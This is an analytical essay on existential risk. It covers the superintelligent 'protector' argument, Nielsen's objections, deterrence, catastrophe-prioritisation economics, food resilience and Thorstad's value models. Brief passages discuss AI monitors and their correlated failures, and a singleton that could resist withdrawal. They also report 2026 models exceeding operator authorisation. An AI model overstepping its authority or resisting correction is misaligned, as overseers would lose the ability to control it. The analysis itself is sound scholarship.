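Suppose twenty developers each have a 95% chance of aligning their system, independently of the others. If only the first system matters, the chance of a good outcome is 95%. If all twenty have to succeed, it is 0.95^20, or 36%, and it keeps falling as more people build such systems. Yudkowsky compares this case to dealing cards from a deck, since anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. Systems deliberately kept below a certain level of intelligence do not help if they are too weak to stop the others.

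The protector argument is strongest if the first aligned system quickly gains a decisive lead. Yudkowsky expected such a lead because he thought an AI that could improve itself might suddenly become far more intelligent. He imagined it designing proteins, ordering them from laboratories by post, and using them to build the first tiny factories. He guessed this might take about a week once a fast enough AI could predict how proteins fold.

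DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, but nobody has built such factories since, which does not support the idea that protein folding was the main obstacle. AlphaFold was a specialised tool, so its record is weak evidence about a system that could also plan and run experiments. But even a system that thinks very fast has to wait for deliveries and chemical reactions, and a delay of a few months might be enough for a rival to catch up. Yudkowsky himself insisted that any strategy should still leave people better off if the sudden jump never came.

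### What the protector could do about each danger

| Danger | What great intelligence could contribute | What else the protector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Better searches and spacecraft | Rockets, energy and enough warning |
| Super-eruptions | New ways to cool magma or grow food without sunlight | Food stores or factories, built beforehand |
| Nuclear war | Better ways to verify a treaty | Authority over nuclear states, or their consent |
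| Engineered pathogens | Faster design of vaccines and tests | Factories, medical trials and access to laboratories |
| Rival AI systems | Early recognition of dangerous projects | A decisive lead and authority to stop them |
| Dangerous physics experiments | Better predictions | Authority to forbid the experiment |
| Its own errors or changing aims | More careful checking of its own plans | Independent checks that could still stop it |

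Even a superintelligence would need physical resources to protect Earth, for example from a comet. A comet 5 km wide might have a mass of 39 billion tonnes. Changing its velocity by 20 cm/s, enough to save Earth with a year's warning, would take the momentum of 79,000 ten-tonne spacecraft hitting it at 10 km/s. If debris from the impacts multiplied the push as much as it did in the DART test, it would still take about 22,000 spacecraft. A superintelligence might design better nuclear explosives for the job, but somebody would have to build them before the comet appeared.

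Preparing for a super-eruption would also take time. If everyone on Earth needed 0.6 kg of grain a day, feeding them all for five years would take about nine billion tonnes, or three times the world's annual cereal harvest. A protector that took charge a year before the eruption could not store that much. It might instead build factories that grow food from microbes, if it had enough steel, energy and workers. Such factories would make extinction or permanent collapse much less likely, even if nothing could prevent the eruption.

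Great intelligence might help more against pathogens, because much of the delay in making a vaccine comes from research. If the AI cut the delay from 100 days to 50, the outbreak in the earlier example, which doubled every week, would reach about 14,000 infections instead of 2 million. The AI could not eliminate the delay, because vaccines have to be tested in people to see how their bodies respond. To prevent the release, it would need to know what happens inside laboratories and be able to intervene.

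A superintelligence would help most directly with risks from unknown physics. It might have noticed that the second form of lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would add to the explosion, and warned the designers. But it could do nothing about some natural events. Physicists have considered whether empty space might not be in its most stable state. If a bubble of more stable space formed, it would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, and no warning could arrive much before the bubble itself. The protector could forbid experiments that might create such a bubble, but it could not stop one that formed naturally in another galaxy.

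### Nielsen's objection: the knowledge remains

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people who want to make superintelligence safe focus too much on alignment. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who used it, whether or not the AI got out of control.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits in the 1990s, including trained scientists, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. The cult killed dozens of people. Nielsen suggests that such groups have mostly lacked competence, which an AI could supply.

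An aligned AI would refuse the request. But the knowledge needed to cure diseases also helps people cause them, and Nielsen doubts that anyone can separate the two. For example, quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine as well as nuclear weapons. Armies and some open-source developers will want systems that refuse nothing. Nielsen also thinks these will be easier to build, because understanding nature is a clear goal, while people will never fully agree on what an AI should refuse to do. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found in 2023 that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic pathogens.

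Nielsen concludes that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system. Nobody can prevent fires just by designing safe matches. If alignment makes AI more useful without stopping others from misusing what it discovers, developing AI first may even increase the total risk, the opposite of the effect Bostrom describes. Suppose that an aligned AI publishes research that raises the risk from nanotechnology from 10% to 15%, and does not police the technology. With a 20% risk from the AI, the total is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32%, which is worse than the 28% from facing nanotechnology first.

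Some alignment research may also have brought superintelligence closer. Safety researchers helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. This training made ChatGPT polite and useful enough for a mass market, and its success drew enormous investment into AI. Nielsen believes many people working on alignment at the large AI companies have made extinction more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

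One reply is that an aligned AI could refuse to develop any technology that existing institutions could not control. That would slow dangerous research if most scientists depended on such systems, but it would not stop anyone who had a different system.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied, in Nielsen's paraphrase, that alignment must be the goal if the world is heading for a singleton. A protector that could stop everyone else from building an unrestricted AI would resolve most of Nielsen's objection. Nielsen accepts that alignment would matter in that case, but regards it as a subsidiary goal that companies will pay for anyway, since customers want well-behaved products. He would prefer more work on institutions and on defences outside the companies.

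Companies have the strongest reason to pay for alignment that customers can see. A protector would also have to behave well in situations no customer had tested, such as having the power to overrule every government, and the market may supply far too little of that kind of alignment.

The two sides therefore disagree less about alignment than about what would happen after it. An aligned superintelligence could stop other people from building dangerous systems only if it had a decisive lead. To do so, it would have to gain a degree of power that Nielsen calls totalitarian dominance, which would risk permanent tyranny.

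### Aligned systems with different masters

In practice, "aligned" often means that an AI does what its owner wants. Two hostile governments that each had a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be hostile, and would have better weapons. Nielsen expects such conflicts unless governance improves a great deal.

Rivals might not let one government finish its system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The post *On the rationality of deterring ASI* explains that a race for dominance threatens every state because the leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which could leave its rivals at its mercy.

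A government that sincerely wanted to build a superintelligence to protect everyone would face the same problem as one building a missile shield. It could not easily prove its intentions, because it would need the same decisive lead as a government that wanted to conquer everyone. The race to build the AI could also cause a war before the AI was ready. In the earlier example, facing AI first lowered the total risk from 28% to 20.8%. If the race added a risk of about 9% of a war that ended humanity's prospects, it would cancel that advantage.

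Deterrence by sabotage might give governments time to negotiate, but it works by preventing the decisive lead that the protector would need. A singleton formed by consent would not need such a lead. States might agree to build one system jointly, or to let their separate systems enforce a treaty. Either way, they would have to agree on what the AI should do and be able to check that nobody had secretly changed any system's instructions. Aligned AI might help with both tasks, although each state would probably trust only its own.

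### When attack is cheaper than defence

Even a protector without rivals would face people who wanted to cause harm, and harm is often easier to cause than to prevent. Yudkowsky notes that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that no shield can deflect a nuclear explosion. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which anyone can start at almost no cost. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

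Fire protection works, but a weapon far more destructive than fire might require more defence than anyone could afford. The protector could instead prevent attacks, but it would have to watch people, as in Bostrom's scheme of worldwide surveillance. An AI could do this better than human officers in some ways. For example, it could examine hundreds of thousands of false alarms a day without any person seeing the recordings. But everybody would depend on its judgement about whom to stop, and on its refusal to use the same power for anything else.

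### What no system can foresee

Critics of the protector argument also point out that no system can predict everything, so a new technology or an unusual person could surprise even a superintelligence. The most ambitious version of this objection relies on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. The critics infer that nobody, including the AI itself, could establish that it would stay aligned.

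Yudkowsky had already answered this argument. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, yet engineers build chips that multiply numbers reliably, because they choose designs they understand and leave a margin for error. But his answer gives little reassurance about present AI systems, because developers train them on huge amounts of data instead of designing each part, and he himself warned that such networks are hard to understand.

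A simpler reply is that the protector does not have to be perfect. If a terrorist succeeds despite its efforts, they would probably have succeeded more easily without it. The fair comparison is with a world that has no protector but still has vaccines, treaties and police, and can spend the money saved on those defences.

Suppose that the protector has already arrived safely and lowers the risk from everything else from 7.4% per century to 1%. Suppose also that it has a 1% chance per century of failing disastrously, perhaps because its aims change. The total risk is then about 2% per century, and the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 13%, compared with about 1 in 2,200 at 7.4%. That is an enormous improvement, but a constant 2% risk would still eventually bring disaster. Comprehensive safety would require both remaining risks to keep falling.

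The AI could use independent monitors to guard against changes in its own aims. If each of five monitors had a 1% chance of missing a fault, and a majority had to detect the fault for it to be corrected, it would go uncorrected only about once in 100,000 times. But if all five came from the same training process, they might miss the same faults. Even a 0.1% chance that they all failed together would make an uncorrected fault about a hundred times more likely than if they failed independently.

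The comparison must also include errors that people could no longer correct. Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, people can leave, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this would work against a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. Those societies could reveal some of its mistakes, but this would help only if it was willing to learn from them.

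### How close anyone is to building one

Nobody has built a superintelligence or shown how to align one. In 2026, developers reported that much less capable models had gone beyond what their operators had authorised. According to these reports, the models failed to meet a basic requirement for a protector, which is to use only the powers people have given it, though this does not prove that alignment is impossible.

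If a singleton overstepped its authority, its developers could not withdraw it and try again, as they can with other models, unless it let them. By definition, it could prevent any threat to its supremacy. Its developers would therefore have to be sure of its aims before they gave it that power, or give it the power gradually while they could still take it back. Each limit they kept would make a mistake easier to correct but leave the AI less able to stop a determined rival.

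## Choosing which of several catastrophes to avert

Nobody can yet protect humanity from every danger at once, so governments have to choose which dangers to spend money on. A simple rule would be to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule can fail. Even if averting each catastrophe would be worthwhile on its own, averting all of them may leave people worse off than averting only some. (The paper's subtitle mentions Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monster and the whirlpool in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus could avoid either one, but not both.)

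### Willingness to pay and risk aversion

Martin and Pindyck measure benefits and costs as shares of consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use. The benefit of averting a catastrophe is society's willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that it would give up, now and forever, to remove the danger. The cost is the share it would have to give up, as a permanent tax.

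Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing that people get from a little more consumption. It is higher for poor people than for rich ones. The risk-aversion parameter, η (eta), measures how quickly marginal utility rises as consumption falls. Halving consumption doubles marginal utility if η is 1, quadruples it if η is 2, and multiplies it by 16 if η is 4. Economists often use values between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck regard η as partly a policy choice, because it also reflects how much policymakers mind inequality between generations.

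### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose that people consume one unit today and would consume one unit at a later date if nothing went wrong. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at that date unless someone averts them, and each halves consumption. If both strike, people are left with a quarter of a unit. With η = 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C, so

welfare = −1/(consumption today) − 1/(consumption later)

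All the results are negative, and a number closer to zero is better. If society averts neither catastrophe, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it could avert one for free, welfare would be −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides welfare by 1 − w, so the most that society would pay to avert one catastrophe is the w that solves

−3/(1 − w) = −5

The answer is 40%. Averting both for free would give a welfare of −2, and solving −2/(1 − w) = −5 gives a willingness to pay of 60%. That is less than twice 40% because people who have already given up much of their consumption find it harder to give up more.

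Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

It is best to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes, and it does not matter which. Each is worth averting on its own, since people would give up 40% of their consumption to avert it and doing so costs 35%. But after paying to avert the first, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which would cost 35% of what remains. Averting both is best only if each costs less than a third of consumption.

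This example assumes a relatively low cost for averting both, because the second payment is 35% of what is left after the first. If each payment took 35% of the original consumption, people would be left with 30% of it, and welfare would be −6.67, much worse than if they had done nothing.

The second catastrophe also raises the value of averting the first. Society would pay 40% to avert the first, but only 33% if it were the only threat. The second catastrophe would make people poorer, so a further loss would hurt them more. Background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe that people would survive, but lowers the value of averting extinction.

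### Why working down a list can fail

A government might try to deal with the worst danger first, then the next worst, and stop when the next one is no longer worth the cost. Martin and Pindyck show that this can lead to the wrong choice. In their full model, catastrophes strike at random and can strike repeatedly, each time reducing consumption by a random share. They convert the willingness to pay for averting each catastrophe, w, and the cost, τ, into measures of utility:

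B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Any set of catastrophes that society might avert then has the score

(1 + the sum of the B's) / (the product of the (1 + K)'s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise the formula as "benefits add, costs multiply". The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score. Averting nothing scores 1.

In one example with three catastrophes and η = 2, society would pay up to 50% of consumption to avert the first, which would cost 33%. It would pay up to 37.5% to avert either of the others, which would cost 20% each.

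| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government working down the list would avert the first catastrophe, add the second, and then stop, because adding the third lowers the score. The best choice is to avert the second and third but not the first. Averting those two costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the first alone, and society would pay about 55% to be rid of both. The government misses this option because it considers only what to add to the catastrophes it has already chosen to avert.

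In general, the only sure method is to compare every possible set of catastrophes to avert, and there are 128 sets for seven catastrophes and over a thousand for ten. Some catastrophes can be ruled in or out without this comparison. Society should never avert a catastrophe if the cost exceeds society's willingness to pay to avert it. If averting a catastrophe is worth the cost, and it has both the highest willingness to pay and the lowest cost, society should always avert it.

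The ordinary rule also works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. In the 2014 working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck note that all three catastrophes in the example would be worth averting if the costs and benefits were small enough. An asteroid survey costing $500 million would take about 0.0004% of a year's world output, so it would barely reduce what people could spend on other dangers.

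But many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose that there are 200 small catastrophes, that averting each would cost 1.5% of consumption, and that society would be willing to pay up to 2% to avert each. Averting them all would leave people with only 5% of their consumption. With η = 2, it is best to avert 17 of them, and with η = 4, only six.

### An illustration with seven catastrophes

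Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven real dangers, using numbers they call very rough. They assume consumption grows by 2% a year between catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
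| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

With either value of η, society would pay more than the cost to avert each of these dangers on its own. But when η = 2, the best choice is to avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When η = 4, the best choice is to avert only mega-viruses, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods. A higher η gives more weight to rare, severe losses, so climate catastrophe becomes a priority and bioterrorism drops out.

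Choosing the wrong set matters less here than in the earlier examples. By these figures, averting all seven catastrophes would be worse than the best choice by the equivalent of about 1% of consumption with η = 2, and about 2% with η = 4. Averting none would be far worse than averting all seven in this illustration.

The inputs deserve little confidence. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck averaged one estimate of a 50% chance within ten years with others of about 5%. They found no estimates of the cost of averting a mega-virus, so they guessed. Their figures for floods, storms and earthquakes describe an average country, while those for nuclear terrorism describe the United States. They also assume that bioterrorism would kill few people and do harm mainly through panic and lost trade, unlike an engineered pandemic that could threaten humanity's survival.

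### From lost consumption to extinction

The model covers losses that people can survive. If a climate catastrophe cut consumption by 20%, growth of 2% a year would restore the earlier level in about 11 years, although consumption would always be lower than it would have been without the catastrophe. No such recovery is possible after extinction. Martin and Pindyck leave out nuclear war and asteroid impacts, which they consider much less likely than the seven dangers in the table.

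The model treats the death of a given share of the population as at least as bad as losing five times that share of consumption. A pandemic that killed 3.5% of people would therefore be like losing 17.5% of consumption. But if we applied the same multiple to a pandemic that killed 20%, it would be like losing all consumption. The model would then rate the outcome as infinitely bad, and no price would be too high to prevent it. This makes the model no help in choosing between two dangers that could each end humanity.

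Extinction risk can also change how much people care about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that recognising a greater risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Suppose that someone has a yearly chance m of dying individually, and that humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person values the utility of consuming something next year at (1 − M)(1 − m) times the utility of consuming it now. Someone who cares equally about their descendants values it at

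(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

where b is the birth rate. If the population is constant, births make up for individual deaths and only 1 − M remains. Having children protects a family line against the death of one member, but not against the death of everyone.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, there is a 95% chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years to benefit from an investment made today. At 1% a year, the chance is 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger may make it harder for a society to return to safety. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the extinction risk, since these would also make the future more worth investing in.

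That exception covers much of what people mean by prevention, so the paradox applies mainly to measures that people doubt or that take decades to work. The effect may also be small. Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 over a century is about 0.18% a year, whereas Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically discount the future by about 5% a year for all reasons combined. Raising the discount rate from 5% to 5.18% reduces the present value of a benefit 50 years away by about 9%. Growiec and Prettner offer a theory but no data on how people respond to extinction risk. A better explanation of why governments spend so little on protection seems to be that it is a public good.

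### One programme for two dangers

In Martin and Pindyck's basic model, society pays separately to avert each catastrophe. They also consider bundled catastrophes, which a single programme can avert. If the same inspections and intelligence work would stop both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, society can treat the two as one danger, paying once for both benefits.

Bundling can make it worthwhile to avert a danger that would be too expensive to avert separately. With η = 4, society should not spend a further 3% of consumption to stop bioterrorism. But by the figures in the table, it should extend a programme against nuclear terrorism to cover bioterrorism if this would add less than about 1.9% of consumption to the cost.

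The model also supports partial measures. With η = 2, a society that would give up 50% of its consumption to remove a danger would give up 33% to halve it. Because halving a danger is worth more than half as much as removing it, a programme that halves several dangers can be better value than one that eliminates a single danger at the same cost.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, look for shared defences by dividing the path to extinction into three stages. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three defences, so its probability is

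p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Suppose that these are 10%, 20% and 5%. The risk of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing proportional reductions. In the example, cutting c by four percentage points, from 10% to 6%, lowers the risk of extinction by 40%, while cutting e by the same amount, from 5% to 1%, lowers it by 80%. A probability close to 100% may be especially hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, little can stop the effects from spreading around the world, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflection and food supplies than on a response.

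Each further improvement to a defence usually costs more than the last. A large budget should therefore normally cover all three stages, though a small one may do best by concentrating on one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide money between dangers. They also leave out how defences can interfere with each other. For instance, travel restrictions might slow the spread of a disease but delay research on a treatment.

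One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The crowding forced planes to taxi on the same runway they used for take-off. Similarly, a regional war that posed no direct threat of extinction could stop governments from cooperating against a pandemic.

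### Food without sunlight

Food production that needs little sunlight is a good example of shared resilience, because it would help after a large impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, review 152 documents on how different countries might cope with global catastrophes. They identify several foods that people could still produce:

- Seaweed, especially in parts of the Pacific
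- Fungi grown on wood
- Single-cell protein, made from microbes that feed on methane
- Crops that tolerate cold, in places that stay warm enough

Factories could help produce some of these. Jehn and colleagues suggest converting paper mills, breweries and biorefineries to make food, and point out that American car manufacturers switched to making fighter planes in the Second World War. But a conversion would require trained workers, and engineers would need to prepare the designs beforehand.

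*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers whether people could stay healthy on such foods during a nuclear winter. Assuming that people have prepared and can expand production quickly, it concludes that adequate diets are technically achievable with low-cost foods and present technology, though they might lack some micronutrients. This shows that suitable combinations of foods exist, but it is harder to show that a damaged economy could produce and deliver enough for everyone.

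Even familiar crops may depend on trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that wheat would be the best single frost-resistant crop for New Zealand in a nuclear winter. New Zealand gets some of the highest wheat yields in the world, but it uses imported diesel, fertiliser and pesticides to do so. Less familiar foods need more research. In 2019 scientists were still testing the method that *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes for screening red maple leaf concentrate for toxins.

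Planning to produce food after a catastrophe would cost far less than storing it all in advance. At $250 a tonne, the nine billion tonnes of grain needed to feed everyone for five years would cost $2.25 trillion before storage. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimated the cost of planning, research and development for alternative foods. Their highest estimate was $400 per life saved, for catastrophes that reduced the world's harvest by a tenth.

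That figure depends on guesses about how likely such a catastrophe is, how many people would otherwise starve, and how much a plan would help. It also leaves out most of the cost of building factories and producing the food after the catastrophe. Independent checks would be useful, because Denkenberger later founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes these foods and employs some of the researchers who study them. Still, the first plans and pilot factories are probably cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the true cost per life saved is many times higher.

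### Broad and targeted measures

A measure that covers three dangers can still cover only a small part of the total risk. Ord's estimates for impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war add up to about 0.11% over a century, nearly all of it from nuclear war. If food without sunlight halved all three risks, it would lower the total by about 0.055 percentage points. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so a targeted measure that reduced it by only a sixtieth would achieve as much. (Preparing food could also save billions of lives in catastrophes that humanity would survive anyway, which this comparison leaves out.)

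Targeted measures work best against well-understood dangers. An asteroid survey can nearly eliminate the risk it addresses, whereas stored food only reduces the harm from an impact. Broad measures work better when nobody knows which danger will come next. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation able to handle lesser catastrophes would also have more resources and foresight, and be better able to cooperate, when threatened with extinction. That is plausible, but the benefit is hard to measure, and people could use the same argument to justify almost any improvement in government.

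Preparing for one danger can make a country more vulnerable to another. Jehn and colleagues find that a large industrial base would help produce food without sunlight, but that dependence on advanced technology would make a long power failure more damaging. A nuclear war could block sunlight and also cut off power, since a warhead exploding high in the atmosphere can disable electrical equipment over a wide area. Factories that make food from methane would then be of little use without backup power.

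Isolation has similar drawbacks. Island nations had fewer excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, about 65 per 100,000 people compared with 194 elsewhere, but many islands import their fuel and medicines, so a collapse of trade could hurt them badly. Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place on Earth is resilient to every global catastrophe. Australia does best in their review, but it too would depend on trade. They counted how often the literature mentioned or implied that a country was resilient, so their comparison reflects what researchers have studied as well as how safe each country is.

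Broad resilience is weakest against an intelligent attacker. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that people or an AI trying to kill everyone could anticipate plans for survival and act against them, which a volcanic winter cannot do. Stored food and remote shelters might then give little protection, so most of the effort against such dangers has to go into preventing the attack or stopping it early.

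## What reducing risk is worth when other risks remain

How much money these measures deserve depends partly on what a lower risk of extinction is worth. Many people who study existential risk believe both that the risk this century is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because so many people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, even though it seems to support it. If the risk is high in every century, people who avert one catastrophe will probably face another soon, so they gain a few centuries of human life instead of millions of years.

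### The simple model

Thorstad begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gains the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

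At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, four times as much as a single century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If they survive, they gain this century, worth v, and the future that follows it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the cut is worth

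fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of gaining 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of gaining 50v. Both are worth 0.5v, or half a century of human life. But a cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

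Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than v. That is still a great deal, a hundred years of life for more than eight billion people. But very small reductions no longer have enormous value. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth slightly less than one year of one person's life.

Bostrom had reached a very different figure. He assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as if people today could control it. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million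 chance of lasting that long. If today's risk is 20% per century, every century would have to become about 100,000 times safer. Bostrom's figure is reasonable only if the risk will fall to almost nothing after humanity gets through its present dangers.

### Growing value and lasting cuts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and their lives may be better. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow over time. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as the first if growth is linear, 100 times as much if it is quadratic, and 1,000 times as much if it is cubic. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

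| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure in the table above the first-row figure for the same risk, but it raises the figures for low risks far more, because humanity has to survive a long time to reach the most valuable centuries. Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts they would, since demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

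If value grew exponentially, and faster than the chance of survival fell, the future would have infinite expected value. Thorstad considers this implausible. If income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries.

People might also lower the risk in later centuries, for example by founding an institution that lasts. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv in the simple model. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever is worth

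f/(1 − f) × v/r

At a risk of 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only 0.56v, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Eliminating the risk would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would do that.

### Removing one danger for good

The same model gives the value of permanently removing a single danger. Suppose this danger poses a 10% risk per century and all the others together make up the background risk.

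| Background risk per century | Value of the future with the 10% danger | Value without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6v | 4v | 1.4v |
| 10% | 4.3v | 9v | 4.7v |
| 1% | 8.2v | 99v | 91v |
| 0.1% | 8.9v | 999v | 990v |

Removing a 10% danger is worth about 200 times as much when the background risk is 0.1% as when it is 10%. In a world with two 10% dangers and a further risk of 0.1%, removing the first danger would gain about 4.7v and removing the second about 990v. Each removal therefore makes the next one more valuable, and most of the gain comes from removing the last large danger.

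Asteroids and comets are an extreme case. Ord estimates that they pose an existential risk of one in a million per century, out of a total existential risk of about 1 in 6. Permanently removing that danger would be worth about 0.00003v, or roughly the value of one day of the world as it is now. If super-eruptions, at 1 in 10,000, were the only other danger, removing the asteroid and comet risk would be worth about 99v.

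Thorstad applies the same reasoning to biological threats in *Three mistakes*. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction in every century by 1% of its size. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their estimates put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme works only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

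The size of the biological risk matters as much as the background risk. The estimate that Thorstad corrects puts the risk of biological extinction at no more than about 1 in 7,000 per century. With Ord's 1 in 30, which also covers permanent collapse, the cost would be about $150 even after both corrections. Someone who believes the total risk is 20% probably also attributes a good part of it to engineered pathogens, so the higher costs may rest on a biological risk that is too low to fit the background risk they assume.

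### Why recoverable losses are different

Martin and Pindyck found that other dangers make a catastrophe more worth averting if people would survive it, because a further loss hurts more when people are already poorer. A government planning for an ordinary pandemic should therefore spend more if it also expects floods and recessions, which would leave its citizens less able to bear the pandemic's cost. Extinction is different because it leaves nobody to suffer further losses. A second danger that may kill everyone also shortens the time people can expect to enjoy after escaping the first, which is a reason to spend less on preventing the first alone, or to look for measures that reduce both.

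### The time of perils

In the simple model, the risk is constant, but many pessimists think it is only temporarily high. They argue that humanity recently gained the power to destroy itself and will become safe if it learns to control that power. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous stage the time of perils. Thorstad considers the hypothesis that we are in such a stage the best way to hold both that the risk is high today and that reducing it has astronomical value.

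Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the perilous period, and it can never exceed v. The second is the gain afterwards. It combines the higher chance of surviving this century, fr, with the chance of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries and the value of the safe future. With a risk of 20% during the perilous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has these values:

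| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

(The paper's prose gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and its table give 16v.)

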